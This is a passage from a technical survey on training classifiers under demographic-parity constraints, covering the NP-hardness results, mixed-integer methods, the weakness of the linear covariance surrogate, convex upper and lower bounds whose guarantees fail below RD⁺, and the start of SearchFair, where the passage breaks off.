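2 · [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d) ]

ways, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. For 10,000 cases and 10 features this is about 5 × 10³³. If d is fixed, the number grows only as a power of n, so the theoretical difficulty comes from having many features.

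A problem is NP-hard if an algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding the linear rule that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard even without a fairness limit. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2006) that even if some linear rule labels 99% of the cases correctly, finding one that labels 51% correctly is NP-hard. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces* (2025) relies on a result that getting close to the best linear rule is hard even for a specific, known distribution of features.

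A limit on RD cannot make this problem easier in general. If we copy every case in a dataset and put one copy in group A and the other in group B, every group-blind rule has an RD of 0 and so meets any limit τ. Finding the most accurate fair rule is then the same as solving the original problem.

A more informative test is to add the limit to an otherwise easy problem, such as minimising the hinge loss over linear rules, which is convex and which standard software solves efficiently. Woodworth and colleagues showed that this problem becomes hard if the signs of the scores must also satisfy equalised odds. They assume that refuting random K-XOR, a problem about random logical formulas, is hard. Under that assumption, for ε and α below 1/8, no polynomial-time algorithm can, in the worst case, find a classifier whose hinge loss is within ε of that of the best fair linear rule and whose decisions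 violate equalised odds by at most α. This holds even if the classifier may be non-linear or randomised. The theorem is stated in terms of exponential time, but the proof establishes only that the time grows faster than any polynomial.

Their proof places a hard dataset in a small group that makes up 1/16 of the population. The rest of the population lies at one of two points, with labels arranged so that the obvious decisions at those points produce the same error rates as the best linear rule on the hard data. A low hinge loss forces the classifier to make roughly those decisions. Equalised odds then forces similar error rates on the small group, so the algorithm must find an accurate classifier for the hard data.

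This theorem doesn't cover demographic parity, which ignores the labels. For linear rules without an intercept, however, a similar construction shows that limiting RD is NP-hard for every τ above 0 and below 1/2:

- Take one of Guruswami and Raghavendra's hard datasets, including a constant feature, and multiply each case's features by its label of 1 or −1. A linear rule labels the original case correctly exactly when the new score is positive.
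- Put these new cases in group A, each entered twice, once with a positive label and once with a negative one. As long as the scores stay between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss in A is 1, whichever cases the rule accepts.
- Make group B equally large, with everyone at a single point that has a feature of its own and a positive label. Accepting B can then cost nothing.

Without a fairness limit, the lowest average loss is 1/2 and is easy to find. With the limit, a classifier that accepts B must also accept at least a share 1 − τ of A, which means labelling that share of the original cases correctly. If no linear classifier can do this, the classifier must reject B, and the loss rises to at least 1. An algorithm that could tell these two outcomes apart would solve the hard problem.

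These are worst-case results about contrived data, and a particular bank's records may be much easier to handle. But unless P = NP, the results rule out any fast, general method that always finds the best single linear rule within the limit.

For two given groups, checking whether a classifier meets a limit on the risk difference only requires counting. Even this check becomes difficult if the limit covers every subgroup that can be defined from several attributes. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a proof that auditing subgroup fairness is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule somewhat better than chance in data that no rule fits perfectly.

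### Exact methods and the sizes they reach

Some researchers keep the step function and accept the cost. They use mixed-integer optimisation, in which some variables can take only whole values. Each case i receives a variable z_i that equals 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. The fairness limit becomes

| average of z_i in A − average of z_i in B | ≤ τ,

and the number of mistakes is also a simple sum of these variables. For a linear rule, two more constraints tie each z_i to the score:

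−M(1 − z_i) ≤ h(x_i) ≤ M·z_i,

where M is a number larger than any score. If z_i is 1, the score cannot be negative, and if z_i is 0, it cannot be positive. Implementations add a small margin to deal with scores of exactly 0.

A solver starts by letting each z_i take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easier to solve and gives a lower bound on the number of mistakes. The solver then picks a case, creates one branch with z_i = 0 and another with z_i = 1, and calculates a new bound for each. It discards a branch when its bound is no better than the best complete solution so far. When no branches remain, that solution must be optimal.

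The solver's speed depends largely on the quality of its bounds, which are poor here. For the eight applicants at b = 0 with M = 10, a score of 1 allows any z_i from 0.1 to 1, and a score of −3 allows any value from 0 to 0.7. Setting all eight variables to 0.5 satisfies every constraint, so the relaxed problem has a gap of 0, although the true RD is 0.5. The solver has to fix many variables before the fairness limit has any effect.

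Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, add that the parity constraint links the variables of all cases, which typically makes the problem harder to solve. They consider the need for at least one binary variable per case a major bottleneck. They also report that, on the smaller datasets where researchers have compared methods, exact solutions were significantly fairer than those of simpler heuristics and no less accurate.

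For linear rules, recent work has reached training sets of 10,000 cases. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, used training sets of this size from five US census datasets, with a time limit of four hours. They limited differences in false-positive rates, the acceptance rates among people with negative labels, across subgroups defined by several attributes. Whenever the solver found a candidate rule, they searched for the subgroup with the largest difference and added a constraint only if it exceeded the limit. No run needed more than 47 of these constraints, although one dataset had 56 million subgroups.

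The rules lost little accuracy and kept almost exactly to the limit on the training data. On new data they exceeded it slightly, mostly by less than half the limit. The result is weaker than the size suggests, for two reasons. A solver that runs out of time returns the best rule it has found, which may not be the best possible. The measure also multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the data, so a limit of 0.01 allows a gap of 0.2 if subgroup members with negative labels make up 5% of all cases.

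Solvers can fail to prove optimality on far smaller problems. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) develops stronger formulations for models that predict a number, with fairness limits at several cut-offs. Its exact method is much faster than one based on the constraints above, but problems with a size m above 100 remain "a daunting task". Němeček and colleagues cite solver improvements of about 22% a year, excluding gains from faster hardware, which would compound to a factor of seven in a decade.

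Small decision trees suit exact methods better. A tree sorts applicants using a few questions about their features and gives the same decision to everyone who reaches the same endpoint, or leaf. A tree with three levels of questions has at most seven questions and eight leaves. With 50 yes/no features, there are at most 50⁷, or about 8 × 10¹¹, ways to choose the questions, however many cases the data contain. Once the questions are fixed, both RD and the number of mistakes depend only on the counts in each leaf. Justin and colleagues report that finding an optimal fair tree takes about as much computation as finding an optimal ordinary tree, because the variables used in the parity constraint are easy to obtain from the ordinary formulation. Researchers have developed similar methods for lists and sets of simple rules, but exact methods are still impractical for large neural networks.

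### The risk difference is linear in acceptance probabilities

The obstacles so far concern classifiers that give every applicant a definite yes or no, and the parameters that produce those decisions. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) uses a broader definition, in which a classifier assigns each person a probability of acceptance. If q(x) is this probability for people with features x, then

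RD = Σ q(x) · [ P(x | A) − P(x | B) ],

where the sum runs over all values of x. The terms in brackets are fixed properties of the population, so RD is a weighted sum of the acceptance probabilities. The condition |RD| ≤ τ becomes two linear inequalities, and the set of permitted q is convex. The expected share of mistakes is linear in q too. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) builds on this fact and writes demographic parity as a set of equations between average predictions.

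In the running example, mixing the decisions of two rules gives a different RD from averaging their parameters. Averaging b = −2 and b = 2 gives b = 0, which has an RD of 0.5. Tossing a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the same two rules gives an RD of −0.25, the average of their risk differences. Using b = −2 with probability 2/3 and b = 0 with probability 1/3 gives an RD of exactly 0, without accepting everyone or no one.

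Not every fairness measure is linear in this way. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes acceptance rates from measures such as the false discovery rate, the share of accepted people whose label is negative. The denominator of that rate is the number of accepted people, which changes with the classifier. *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization* (Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai, 2018) gives a lending example with the same complication. It penalises the squared difference between women's and men's shares of the approved borrowers, and the resulting objective has a local minimum that is not the best solution. RD avoids this complication because it divides by the group sizes, which the classifier cannot change.

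Linearity also helps to show how much difficulty fairness adds. Alabi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of groups, a developer can find a nearly optimal randomised classifier under a fairness limit by making a polynomial number of calls to a program that minimises a weighted count of mistakes without one. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) obtains a related result for large families of subgroups, using a second program that searches for the subgroup where the unfairness is greatest. Minimising mistakes is NP-hard for linear rules even without a fairness limit, so developers have to replace the first program with training methods that usually work well.

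*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) replaces yes/no decisions with expected values, which gives convex constraints on a neural network's outputs. Training remains non-convex because those outputs are still complicated functions of the network's parameters. The fairness guarantee also applies to probabilities, so it covers a firm's decisions only if the firm uses those probabilities to draw lots, and not if it accepts everyone whose probability is above 0.5. For example, if a network outputs 0.51 for everyone in group A and 0.49 for everyone in group B, the gap in average probability is 0.02, but the 0.5 cutoff produces a risk difference of 1.

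## What happens if the step function is replaced by a straight line?

The simplest surrogate for the step function is the straight line κ(s) = s, which puts each applicant's score in place of the yes/no decision. RD then turns into the difference between the groups' average scores, the score gap:

G = average score in A − average score in B.

For a linear rule, G is a linear function of the parameters, so a convex problem can include both an upper and a lower limit on G. Several well-known methods replace the step function with a straight line, although their inventors arrived at this in different ways.

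### The covariance constraint

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted a classifier that does not use group membership when it decides and still accepts both groups at similar rates. They measured similarity by the ratio of the acceptance rates. Because this ratio is non-convex and has flat stretches, as RD does, they replaced it in training with the covariance between group membership and the score. With z_i = 1 for members of A, z_i = 0 for members of B, z̄ for the average of the z_i and n for the number of people, this is

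Cov = (1/n) · Σ (z_i − z̄) · h(x_i).

The developer then minimises an ordinary convex loss subject to −c ≤ Cov ≤ c, where c is a chosen limit.

Zafar and colleagues justify this by calling the covariance convex, but the two-sided limit is a convex constraint only because the covariance of a linear rule is linear in the parameters. The argument extends to classifiers that use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. These classifiers score a person by a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases, so the covariance is linear in the weights.

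The covariance is the score gap multiplied by a constant. For a member of A, z_i − z̄ equals 1 − n_A/n, or n_B/n. For a member of B it equals −n_A/n. Therefore

Cov = (1/n) · [ (n_B/n) · Σ_A h(x_i) − (n_A/n) · Σ_B h(x_i) ] = (n_A · n_B / n²) · G.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) states this identity as a theorem. The same steps with decisions in place of scores give (n_A · n_B / n²) · RD, so the covariance constraint limits a version of RD in which the score replaces the step function. The factor n_A · n_B / n² is 1/4 when the groups are equal in size and 0.0475 when one group makes up 5% of the people, so the same c permits a score gap about five times as wide when the groups are that unequal.

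Zafar and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and support vector machines on Adult and on a bank's records of 41,188 marketing contacts. As they lowered c, the acceptance rates moved closer together, and on the training data equal rates corresponded to a covariance of zero. On Adult, the constrained classifiers accepted more women and fewer men. On the bank data, the classifiers levelled down, only rejecting more people from the favoured age groups. Partly for this reason, Zafar and colleagues also propose the reverse problem of minimising the size of the covariance while limiting the rise in loss. One version limits the loss person by person, so that no one in the favoured group loses an acceptance. This version was less accurate at the same ratio of acceptance rates.

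### Two other routes to the same constraint

*Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) starts from equality of opportunity. It requires the average loss among people with positive labels to be similar in the two groups, and uses the linear loss (1 − y·h(x))/2 for this constraint. These people all have y = 1, so the difference between the groups' average losses is minus half their score gap. Applying the formula with y = 1 to everyone, whatever their label, gives a limit on G/2.

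If the limit is zero, a developer who uses a linear rule can enforce it by changing the data. Suppose members of A average 2 more exam marks and 1 more year of experience than members of B. The new feature "experience minus half the exam mark" then has the same average in both groups. In general, let u_j be the difference between the groups' averages on feature j, and let i be the feature with the largest difference. The developer replaces every other feature x_j with x_j − x_i · u_j/u_i and drops x_i. Every linear rule on the new features has G = 0, so the developer can use any standard training program for linear rules.

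Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, looked for convex bounds on the step function. If all scores s lie between −M and M, then 1[s > 0] is at most 1 + s/M, and −1[s > 0] is at most −s/M. Using these bounds in RD and in −RD gives

G/M − 1 ≤ RD ≤ G/M + 1.

This link is so loose that G = 0 allows every risk difference from −1 to 1. A developer would need G ≤ −M(1 − τ) to guarantee RD ≤ τ, and would need G ≥ M(1 − τ) to guarantee −RD ≤ τ. No classifier can satisfy both if τ is below 1. Olfat and Aswani instead merge M and the tolerance into one adjustable limit on |G|, which gives up the guarantee. They note that the result is equivalent to Zafar and colleagues' constraint and call it "fairly weak".

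### Equal averages with unequal acceptance rates

The eight applicants show how weak the covariance constraint is. The scores in A are 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the scores in B are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are 0, so the classifier meets the constraint even at c = 0, but its risk difference is 0.5.

Larger groups allow worse cases. Suppose A has 99 people with a score of 1 and one with −99, and B has 99 people with a score of −1 and one with 99. Both average scores are again 0, but the classifier accepts 99% of A and 1% of B, so RD is 0.98.

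Olfat and Aswani tried to strengthen the constraint by also limiting the difference between the two groups' score variances, but this makes the problem non-convex. It would not help with the eight applicants, because B's scores are A's scores with the signs reversed, so both groups have a variance of 3.

A limit on the covariance can also exclude a classifier whose RD is 0. If the scores are 5, −1, −1, −1 in A and 1, −1, −1, −1 in B, the classifier accepts one person in four from each group, so RD is 0. The averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so G = 1 and the covariance is 1/4. Any limit below 1/4 excludes this classifier. Zafar and colleagues claim that equal acceptance rates imply a covariance of approximately zero in a sufficiently large training set. This example contradicts them however large the set is, because copying each person any number of times changes neither the acceptance rates nor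 the averages. Elsewhere they are more careful and call the relation between their limit and the ratio of acceptance rates "only empirically observed".

Another problem is that G depends on the scale of the scores, while RD does not. Dividing every score by ten divides G by ten without changing any decisions. For any c above 0, a rule with a large risk difference can therefore satisfy the constraint if its scores are small enough. The training loss discourages such shrinking, because the hinge and logistic losses penalise even scores on the correct side of 0 if they are close to it. How far the scores shrink depends on the data and the loss, so a given c does not correspond to a fixed value of RD.

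### The intercept has no effect

Adding the same number b to every score raises both groups' averages by b, so G does not change. Equivalently, the weights z_i − z̄ in the covariance add up to zero. For the eight applicants, G is 0 at every b, although RD varies between −0.25 and 0.5.

When Lohaus and colleagues mapped straight-line classifiers, changing the intercept changed the true risk difference but not the linear surrogate. In training, the constraint therefore affects only the other parameters, and the loss alone determines the intercept. Since the loss does not depend on group membership, minimising it can put the cut-off where the two groups' acceptance rates are far apart.

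### A few extreme scores can settle the average

An applicant with a score of 99 affects a group's average as much as 99 applicants with a score of 1, but adds only one person to the number accepted. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) classed more than 5% of the test scores on Adult and on a criminal-justice dataset as extreme.

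One person with extreme feature values can greatly reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained with the linear penalty. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, trained logistic regression on a small artificial dataset with the penalty λ·G added to the loss, choosing λ to bring the true risk difference down to 0.03. This lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.74. They then added one person to group B, with a positive label and a value of 1,000 on both features. The classifier without a penalty did not change, because it already accepted this person. With the penalty, accuracy at the same risk difference fell to 0.53, because a slightly larger coefficient on either feature now raised B's average so much that the reduction in the penalty outweighed many mistakes.

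They also proved that training can break down completely. The penalty λ·G has no absolute value around it, so it can fall without limit as B's average rises above A's. Consider a yes/no feature that is more common in A than in B. Pushing its weight towards minus infinity lowers the penalty, but also causes growing losses on people who have the feature and a positive label. The penalty wins if λ is above

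(share of all people with the feature and a positive label) / (share of A with the feature − share of B with the feature).

On the Adult dataset, an indicator for jobs in protective services gave a critical value of only about 0.066. A two-sided limit such as −c ≤ Cov ≤ c prevents this runaway because it keeps G from falling below a fixed value, but a few people can still determine the averages.

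### Flexible models can satisfy the constraint without becoming fairer

Suppose each group has 500 people and G is 0.2. Raising the scores of five people in B by 20 each adds 100 to B's total and 0.2 to its average, which brings G to 0. If those five have positive labels and already score above 1, their hinge loss stays at 0 and their decisions stay the same, so RD doesn't change.

A linear rule with a few features cannot easily change the scores of only a few training cases, because changing a weight moves the scores of everyone who has that feature. A kernel classifier can adjust those few scores almost independently, and a deep network can learn a feature that singles out those cases. The usual way to limit this is regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that penalises large parameters or complicated score functions.

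Lohaus and colleagues tested this with a kernel classifier on 1,000 training cases from Adult, varying the strength of the regularisation and the fairness limit on the linear surrogate. Tightening the limit had no effect on the risk difference in the test data when regularisation was weak, and reduced it only when regularisation was strong enough to keep the model simple. Regularisation, which was meant to control accuracy, therefore influenced fairness more than the fairness limit did.

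They also compared methods on six datasets, with the fairness limit set to zero and the other settings chosen for accuracy alone. The table shows results for Zafar and colleagues' constraint on four of these datasets. The linear kernel gives a linear rule, and the radial kernel gives a flexible one. All values are absolute test results averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Kernel | RD, no constraint | RD, constraint | G, no constraint | G, constraint |
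|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | linear | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Adult | radial | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Dutch | linear | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Dutch | radial | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| CelebA | linear | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | radial | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Communities | linear | 0.65 | 0.15 | 3.25 | 0.09 |
| Communities | radial | 0.67 | 0.45 | 2.64 | 0.22 |

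The constraint reduced the score gap by at least 85% in every row, so the optimisation succeeded. But with the radial kernel on Adult, the score gap almost vanished while the risk difference hardly changed. Flexibility is one cause of failure, but the linear rule also failed on CelebA, where the task is to predict from descriptions of celebrity photographs whether the person is smiling. It was hardly any fairer with the constraint than without it. The linear rule's perfect result on Adult is less impressive because its error rate of 0.24 is the same as that of a classifier that rejects everyone. The constraint succeeded most clearly on Dutch, where the linear rule's risk difference fell from 0.17 to 0.03 while its error rate rose from 0.19 to 0.23.

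Results improve when developers also consider fairness in choosing the other settings. Donini and colleagues shortlisted all settings that reached at least 90% of the best accuracy and chose the fairest. When Lohaus and colleagues used this procedure, the linear constraints did much better on most datasets, but still failed on CelebA with a linear kernel. They object that this makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. That matters to anyone who wants to understand the method, but less to a developer who only needs a model with a small measured RD.

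### A guarantee that comes too late

Donini and colleagues gave a condition under which the linear surrogate is close to the true measure. Stated for demographic parity, it uses the quantity

D = ½ · ( |average of sign(h) − h in A| + |average of sign(h) − h in B| ),

where sign(h) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Since RD is half the difference between the groups' averages of sign(h), it follows that

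|RD| ≤ |G|/2 + D.

If D is small, a small score gap guarantees a small risk difference. For the eight applicants, the average of sign(h) is 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, and both average scores are 0, so D is 0.5. The bound is then |RD| ≤ 0.5, which is correct but too loose to guarantee a small risk difference.

Donini and colleagues measured the equality-of-opportunity version of D on their real and artificial datasets. They found values between 0.02 and 0.06 and concluded that the approximation is good in practice. On the real datasets, their method reduced the gap in acceptance rates among people with positive labels. For example, the gap fell from 0.25 to 0.10 for a linear rule on a dataset about drug use. On the Adult dataset it fell from 0.09 to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.75, about what rejecting everyone would achieve.

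Lohaus and colleagues reply that D is a non-convex function of the parameters, so a developer cannot easily limit it during training. Donini and colleagues calculate D only after training, when RD can be calculated directly. The condition would be useful in advance if D were small for every classifier in some family, but nobody has identified such a family. Linear rules with unrestricted parameters do not qualify, because multiplying all the scores by a large number can make D arbitrarily large. D is not always small in practice either. For the linear rule on CelebA, RD was 0.21 and the score gap was 0.02, so D was about 0.2 or more.

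Researchers still prove guarantees for the relaxed measure. *FairSplit* (2026) confines a classifier to part of a model's internal representation and gives a bound on "a continuous relaxation of the demographic parity gap". The bound covers more than two groups but does not limit the gap in the classifier's actual decisions.

### When the linear constraint is good enough

The linear constraint works well if the two groups' score distributions differ only in position. Equal averages then make the distributions identical, so RD is 0 at every cut-off and the missing intercept does no harm. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, |RD| is at most about 0.4 · |G|/σ, so a score gap |G| below σ/8 keeps |RD| under 0.05.

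Two groups with the same average score can still have different acceptance rates if their scores are spread differently. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the classifier accepts those above 0. If both groups average −1, but the standard deviation is 1 in A and 2 in B, the classifier accepts 16% of A and 31% of B. A developer can check for this by plotting the two score distributions after training. The linear constraint is most plausible as a substitute for the risk difference when the model is simple and well-regularised, and its scores combine many features and have no outliers.

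Even then, the developer has to find c by trial, training with several limits, measuring RD on data not used in training, and keeping a model that meets the tolerance. Khatti and colleagues enforced a minimum ratio of acceptance rates on Adult and on a law-school dataset by limiting the covariance, but found it hard to determine which limit corresponds to a given ratio.

Sometimes no value of c is strict enough. The two-sided constraint is tightest at c = 0, and a model like the one for the eight applicants still has an RD of 0.5 there. Bendekgey and Sudderth recommend a one-sided penalty for this reason. The developer raises λ step by step and monitors RD instead of G, even if this pushes the favoured group's average score below the other group's. The search may still fail, because RD can remain too large until λ is so large that training breaks down.

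## Can convex bounds guarantee a small risk difference?

A straight line lies above the step function for some scores and below it for others, so the score gap can overstate or understate RD. Wu and colleagues instead use two curves, one never below the step function and one never above it. The first gives an upper bound on RD and the second a lower bound. If a classifier's upper bound is at most τ and its lower bound is at least −τ, then |RD| ≤ τ. Both conditions are convex, so ordinary software can find the best classifier that meets them, if there is one.

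### One curve above the step function and one below

The construction starts from an identity given earlier: RD is the acceptance rate of A plus the refusal rate of B, minus 1. Both rates now have a plus sign, so a function that overestimates the step function also overestimates RD. With a convex function κ in place of the step function, RD becomes

RD_κ = (average of κ(h(x)) in A) + (average of κ(−h(x)) in B) − 1.

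RD_δ has the same form as RD_κ, but with a concave function δ in place of the convex function κ. For a linear rule, RD_κ is convex in the parameters and RD_δ is concave, so the constraints RD_κ ≤ c₁ and −RD_δ ≤ c₂ each define a convex set of parameters, and their intersection is also convex.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues use the hinge pair, κ(a) = max(a + 1, 0) and δ(a) = min(a, 1). This pair gives the following values for the eight applicants.

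| Group | a | κ(a) | Average | δ(a) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a = h(x) | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1.5 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 |
| B, a = −h(x) | −3, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 | −3, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The upper bound is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2 and the lower bound is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The true risk difference of 0.5 lies between them, but every risk difference lies between −1 and 1, so the bounds add no information.

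### From the bounds to refined thresholds

Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds by comparing RD and its surrogate with the most extreme values each can take on the given data. For people with features x, let u = P(x | A)/P(x) and v = P(x | B)/P(x). Accepting them contributes u to the sum of A's acceptance rate and B's rejection rate, and rejecting them contributes v. The classifier with the lowest possible risk difference, −RD⁺, therefore accepts when u is smaller than v and rejects otherwise. Any other classifier's risk difference exceeds −RD⁺ by the population average of a quantity that equals |u − v| where the two classifiers decide differently and zero elsewhere.

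RD_κ also has a lowest possible value, RD_κ⁻, which a classifier reaches by giving each x the score that minimises the surrogate at that x. If the score has the opposite sign to the minimising one, the surrogate is higher by at least ψ(µ), where µ = |u − v|.

Suppose the groups are equal in size, with u = 1.2 and v = 0.8. For a score a between −1 and 1, the hinge surrogate is

1.2 · (1 + a) + 0.8 · (1 − a) − 1 = 1 + 0.4a.

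A score of −1 gives the smallest loss, 0.6. Among non-negative scores, 0 gives the smallest loss, 1. The two losses differ by 0.4, which equals u − v. The same calculation works for any u and v, so the hinge pair has ψ(µ) = µ.

Because ψ is convex, the inequality survives averaging over all x, and solving it for RD gives the two bounds that Wu and colleagues state as a corollary:

RD ≤ −RD⁺ + ψ⁻¹(RD_κ − RD_κ⁻)

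RD ≥ RD⁺ − ψ⁻¹(RD_δ⁺ − RD_δ),

where RD_δ⁺ is the highest possible value of RD_δ. To guarantee −τ ≤ RD ≤ τ, a developer therefore needs the refined thresholds

RD_κ ≤ ψ(τ + RD⁺) + RD_κ⁻

−RD_δ ≤ ψ(τ + RD⁺) − RD_δ⁺.

The corollary is a better starting point for implementing the method than the final optimisation problem in the published paper, which has two sign errors in its second threshold. It uses −τ instead of τ, and it adds RD_δ⁺ instead of subtracting it. The earlier preprint by Zhang and colleagues has only the RD_δ⁺ error. With the hinge pair, the published thresholds sum to 2·RD⁺ for any τ.

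Both versions also list ψ(µ) = µ² for the square pair κ(a) = (a + 1)² and δ(a) = 1 − (1 − a)², but their own definition gives µ²/2 when the groups are equal in size. Using µ² makes the thresholds too loose to support the guarantee.

### Why the guarantee needs a tolerance of at least RD⁺

For the hinge pair, the cheapest score for each x is always 1 or −1, and the extreme values work out as RD_κ⁻ = 1 − 2·RD⁺ and RD_δ⁺ = 2·RD⁺ − 1. The corollary then simplifies to

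RD_δ + (1 − RD⁺) ≤ RD ≤ RD_κ − (1 − RD⁺).

The refinement thus moves each bound inwards by 1 − RD⁺. On Adult, where RD⁺ is 0.967, this is an improvement of only 0.033.

The difference κ(a) − δ(a) equals 1 for scores between −1 and 1 and |a| outside that range, so it is never below 1. RD_κ − RD_δ is the sum of this difference's averages in the two groups, so the original bounds are at least 2 apart. After the refinement, they are still at least 2 − 2(1 − RD⁺) = 2·RD⁺ apart, which is the length of the whole range of possible risk differences, from −RD⁺ to RD⁺. Both bounds can fit between −τ and τ only if τ is at least RD⁺, and in that case every classifier's risk difference is between −τ and τ even without a constraint.

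The thresholds lead to the same conclusion. Each equals 1 + τ − RD⁺, and a classifier can meet both only if their sum is at least 2.

| Data | RD⁺ | Each threshold at τ = 0.05 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.967 | 0.083 | 0.166 |
| Dutch | 0.516 | 0.534 | 1.068 |
| Adult, shuffled | 0.046 | 1.004 | 2.008 |

Only the shuffled data allow a solution, and they already meet the constraint-free criterion. Choosing different tolerances for the two directions doesn't help. If the developer wants −τ₂ ≤ RD ≤ τ₁, then τ₁ + τ₂ must be at least 2·RD⁺. At least one tolerance must therefore be RD⁺ or more, so at least one side of the guarantee excludes nothing.

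The score gap G shows the conflict most clearly. Since κ(a) ≥ a + 1 and δ(a) ≤ a, the first threshold requires G ≤ τ − RD⁺ and the second requires G ≥ RD⁺ − τ. For Dutch at τ = 0.05, the average score in A would have to be both at least 0.466 below the average in B and at least 0.466 above it.

Choosing a different curve does not remove the problem. In all the pairs that Wu and colleagues list, δ(a) = 1 − κ(−a), which makes the second constraint the same as the first applied to −h. With equal tolerances, the two thresholds are also equal, so if some h meets both constraints, −h does too. By convexity, so does their average, which gives everyone a score of 0. Scores extremely close to 0 then meet the constraints too, at least up to a vanishingly small margin, and such scores can produce any set of decisions, including the most unequal one. So no correct guarantee can hold for a tolerance below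 RD⁺. The argument also covers linear rules, because multiplying all the parameters by a tiny positive number moves the scores close to 0 without changing any decisions. In that case, RD⁺ is replaced by the largest risk difference of any linear rule.

Lohaus and colleagues met the same obstacle when they applied the hinge pair to linear rules on an artificial dataset of 600 people. They found no solution for any symmetric tolerance up to 1.13 or, with a lower tolerance of 0, for any upper tolerance up to 1.95. Since no risk difference exceeds 1, the method failed to find a classifier even under limits that every classifier meets. The algebra above would allow a solution at τ = RD⁺, which is at most 1. The results probably differ because Lohaus and colleagues took the extreme values over linear rules only and because their threshold formula repeats the wrong plus sign. They are still right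 that the guarantees either apply to no classifier or are too loose to be useful.

Tighter convex relaxations can also stop improving fairness beyond a certain point. *Fair and Accurate Regression* reports that, once the fairness limit was low enough, its relaxation kept producing the same model however much further the limit was lowered.

### The convex-concave method

Another option is to keep a single curved surrogate and accept that one of the two constraints is not convex. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) did this for differences in error rates in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, replacing the score in their covariance with min(0, y·h(x)), where y is the true label, 1 or −1. This term is 0 for correctly classified people and becomes more negative the further a misclassified person is from the cut-off. A later journal article by Zafar and colleagues combines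 this constraint and their earlier linear one in a single framework.

Lohaus and colleagues adapted the idea to demographic parity by using min(0, h(x)), which *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) also describes. The surrogate is then the average of min(0, h(x)) in A minus its average in B. The intercept now affects the surrogate. Very high scores no longer matter, because the function is 0 for everyone the classifier accepts, but very low scores still count in full. Among the eight applicants, the values are 0, 0, 0 and −3 in A, and 0, −1, −1 and −1 in B. Both averages are −0.75, so the surrogate is 0 while RD is 0.5, as with the straight line.

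Each constraint on this surrogate is the sum of a convex and a concave part. Convex-concave programming starts from some set of parameters and replaces the concave part with its tangent there, which makes the problem convex. It solves this problem, takes a new tangent at the solution and repeats. A tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so every solution along the way also meets the original surrogate constraints. But the procedure can stop at a local optimum, and a different starting point may lead to a different classifier.

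### What Wu and colleagues' experiments tested

Wu and colleagues compared their method with both of Zafar and colleagues' methods on the Adult and Dutch datasets, using the logistic function for the loss and the hinge pair for fairness. They report that their method reached much smaller risk differences than the other two, and a lower loss than the convex-concave method at the same risk difference. They suggest that this is because the straight line used in one of the other methods approximates the step function poorly, while the convex-concave method gets stuck at local optima.

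These results do not test the guarantee, because Wu and colleagues obtained different risk differences by adjusting c₁ and c₂ directly instead of using the refined thresholds. The limits c₁ and c₂ therefore had to be found by trial, like the limit on the covariance. For a tolerance of 0.05, no classifier could have met the refined thresholds on either dataset.

The adjustable limits may also explain part of the advantage. For Zafar and colleagues' methods, Wu and colleagues set the limit by multiplying the unconstrained classifier's covariance by a factor m, which they varied between 0 and 1. The strictest setting, m = 0, can bring the covariance to 0 but cannot reverse its sign. With the hinge pair, G must lie between 1 − c₂ and c₁ − 1, so setting c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 1.1, for instance, forces G to be −0.1. If A still has the higher acceptance rate when the average scores are equal, favouring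 B in this way can reduce RD further.

### SearchFair: one bound and a search

Lohaus and colleagues gave up on certifying fairness from the surrogate's value. Their method, SearchFair, uses a convex bound only to generate a series of classifiers and measures the true risk difference of each by counting decisions. For a given weight λ, it trains the classifier that minimises

L(h) + λ · R(h) + β · Ω(h),

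where L is a convex loss, R is a convex approximation of the signed risk difference, and Ω is a regularisation term with weight β. Since there is no absolute value around R, a larger λ keeps pushing in the same direction, even after the two acceptance rates have become equal.

The search proceeds as follows:

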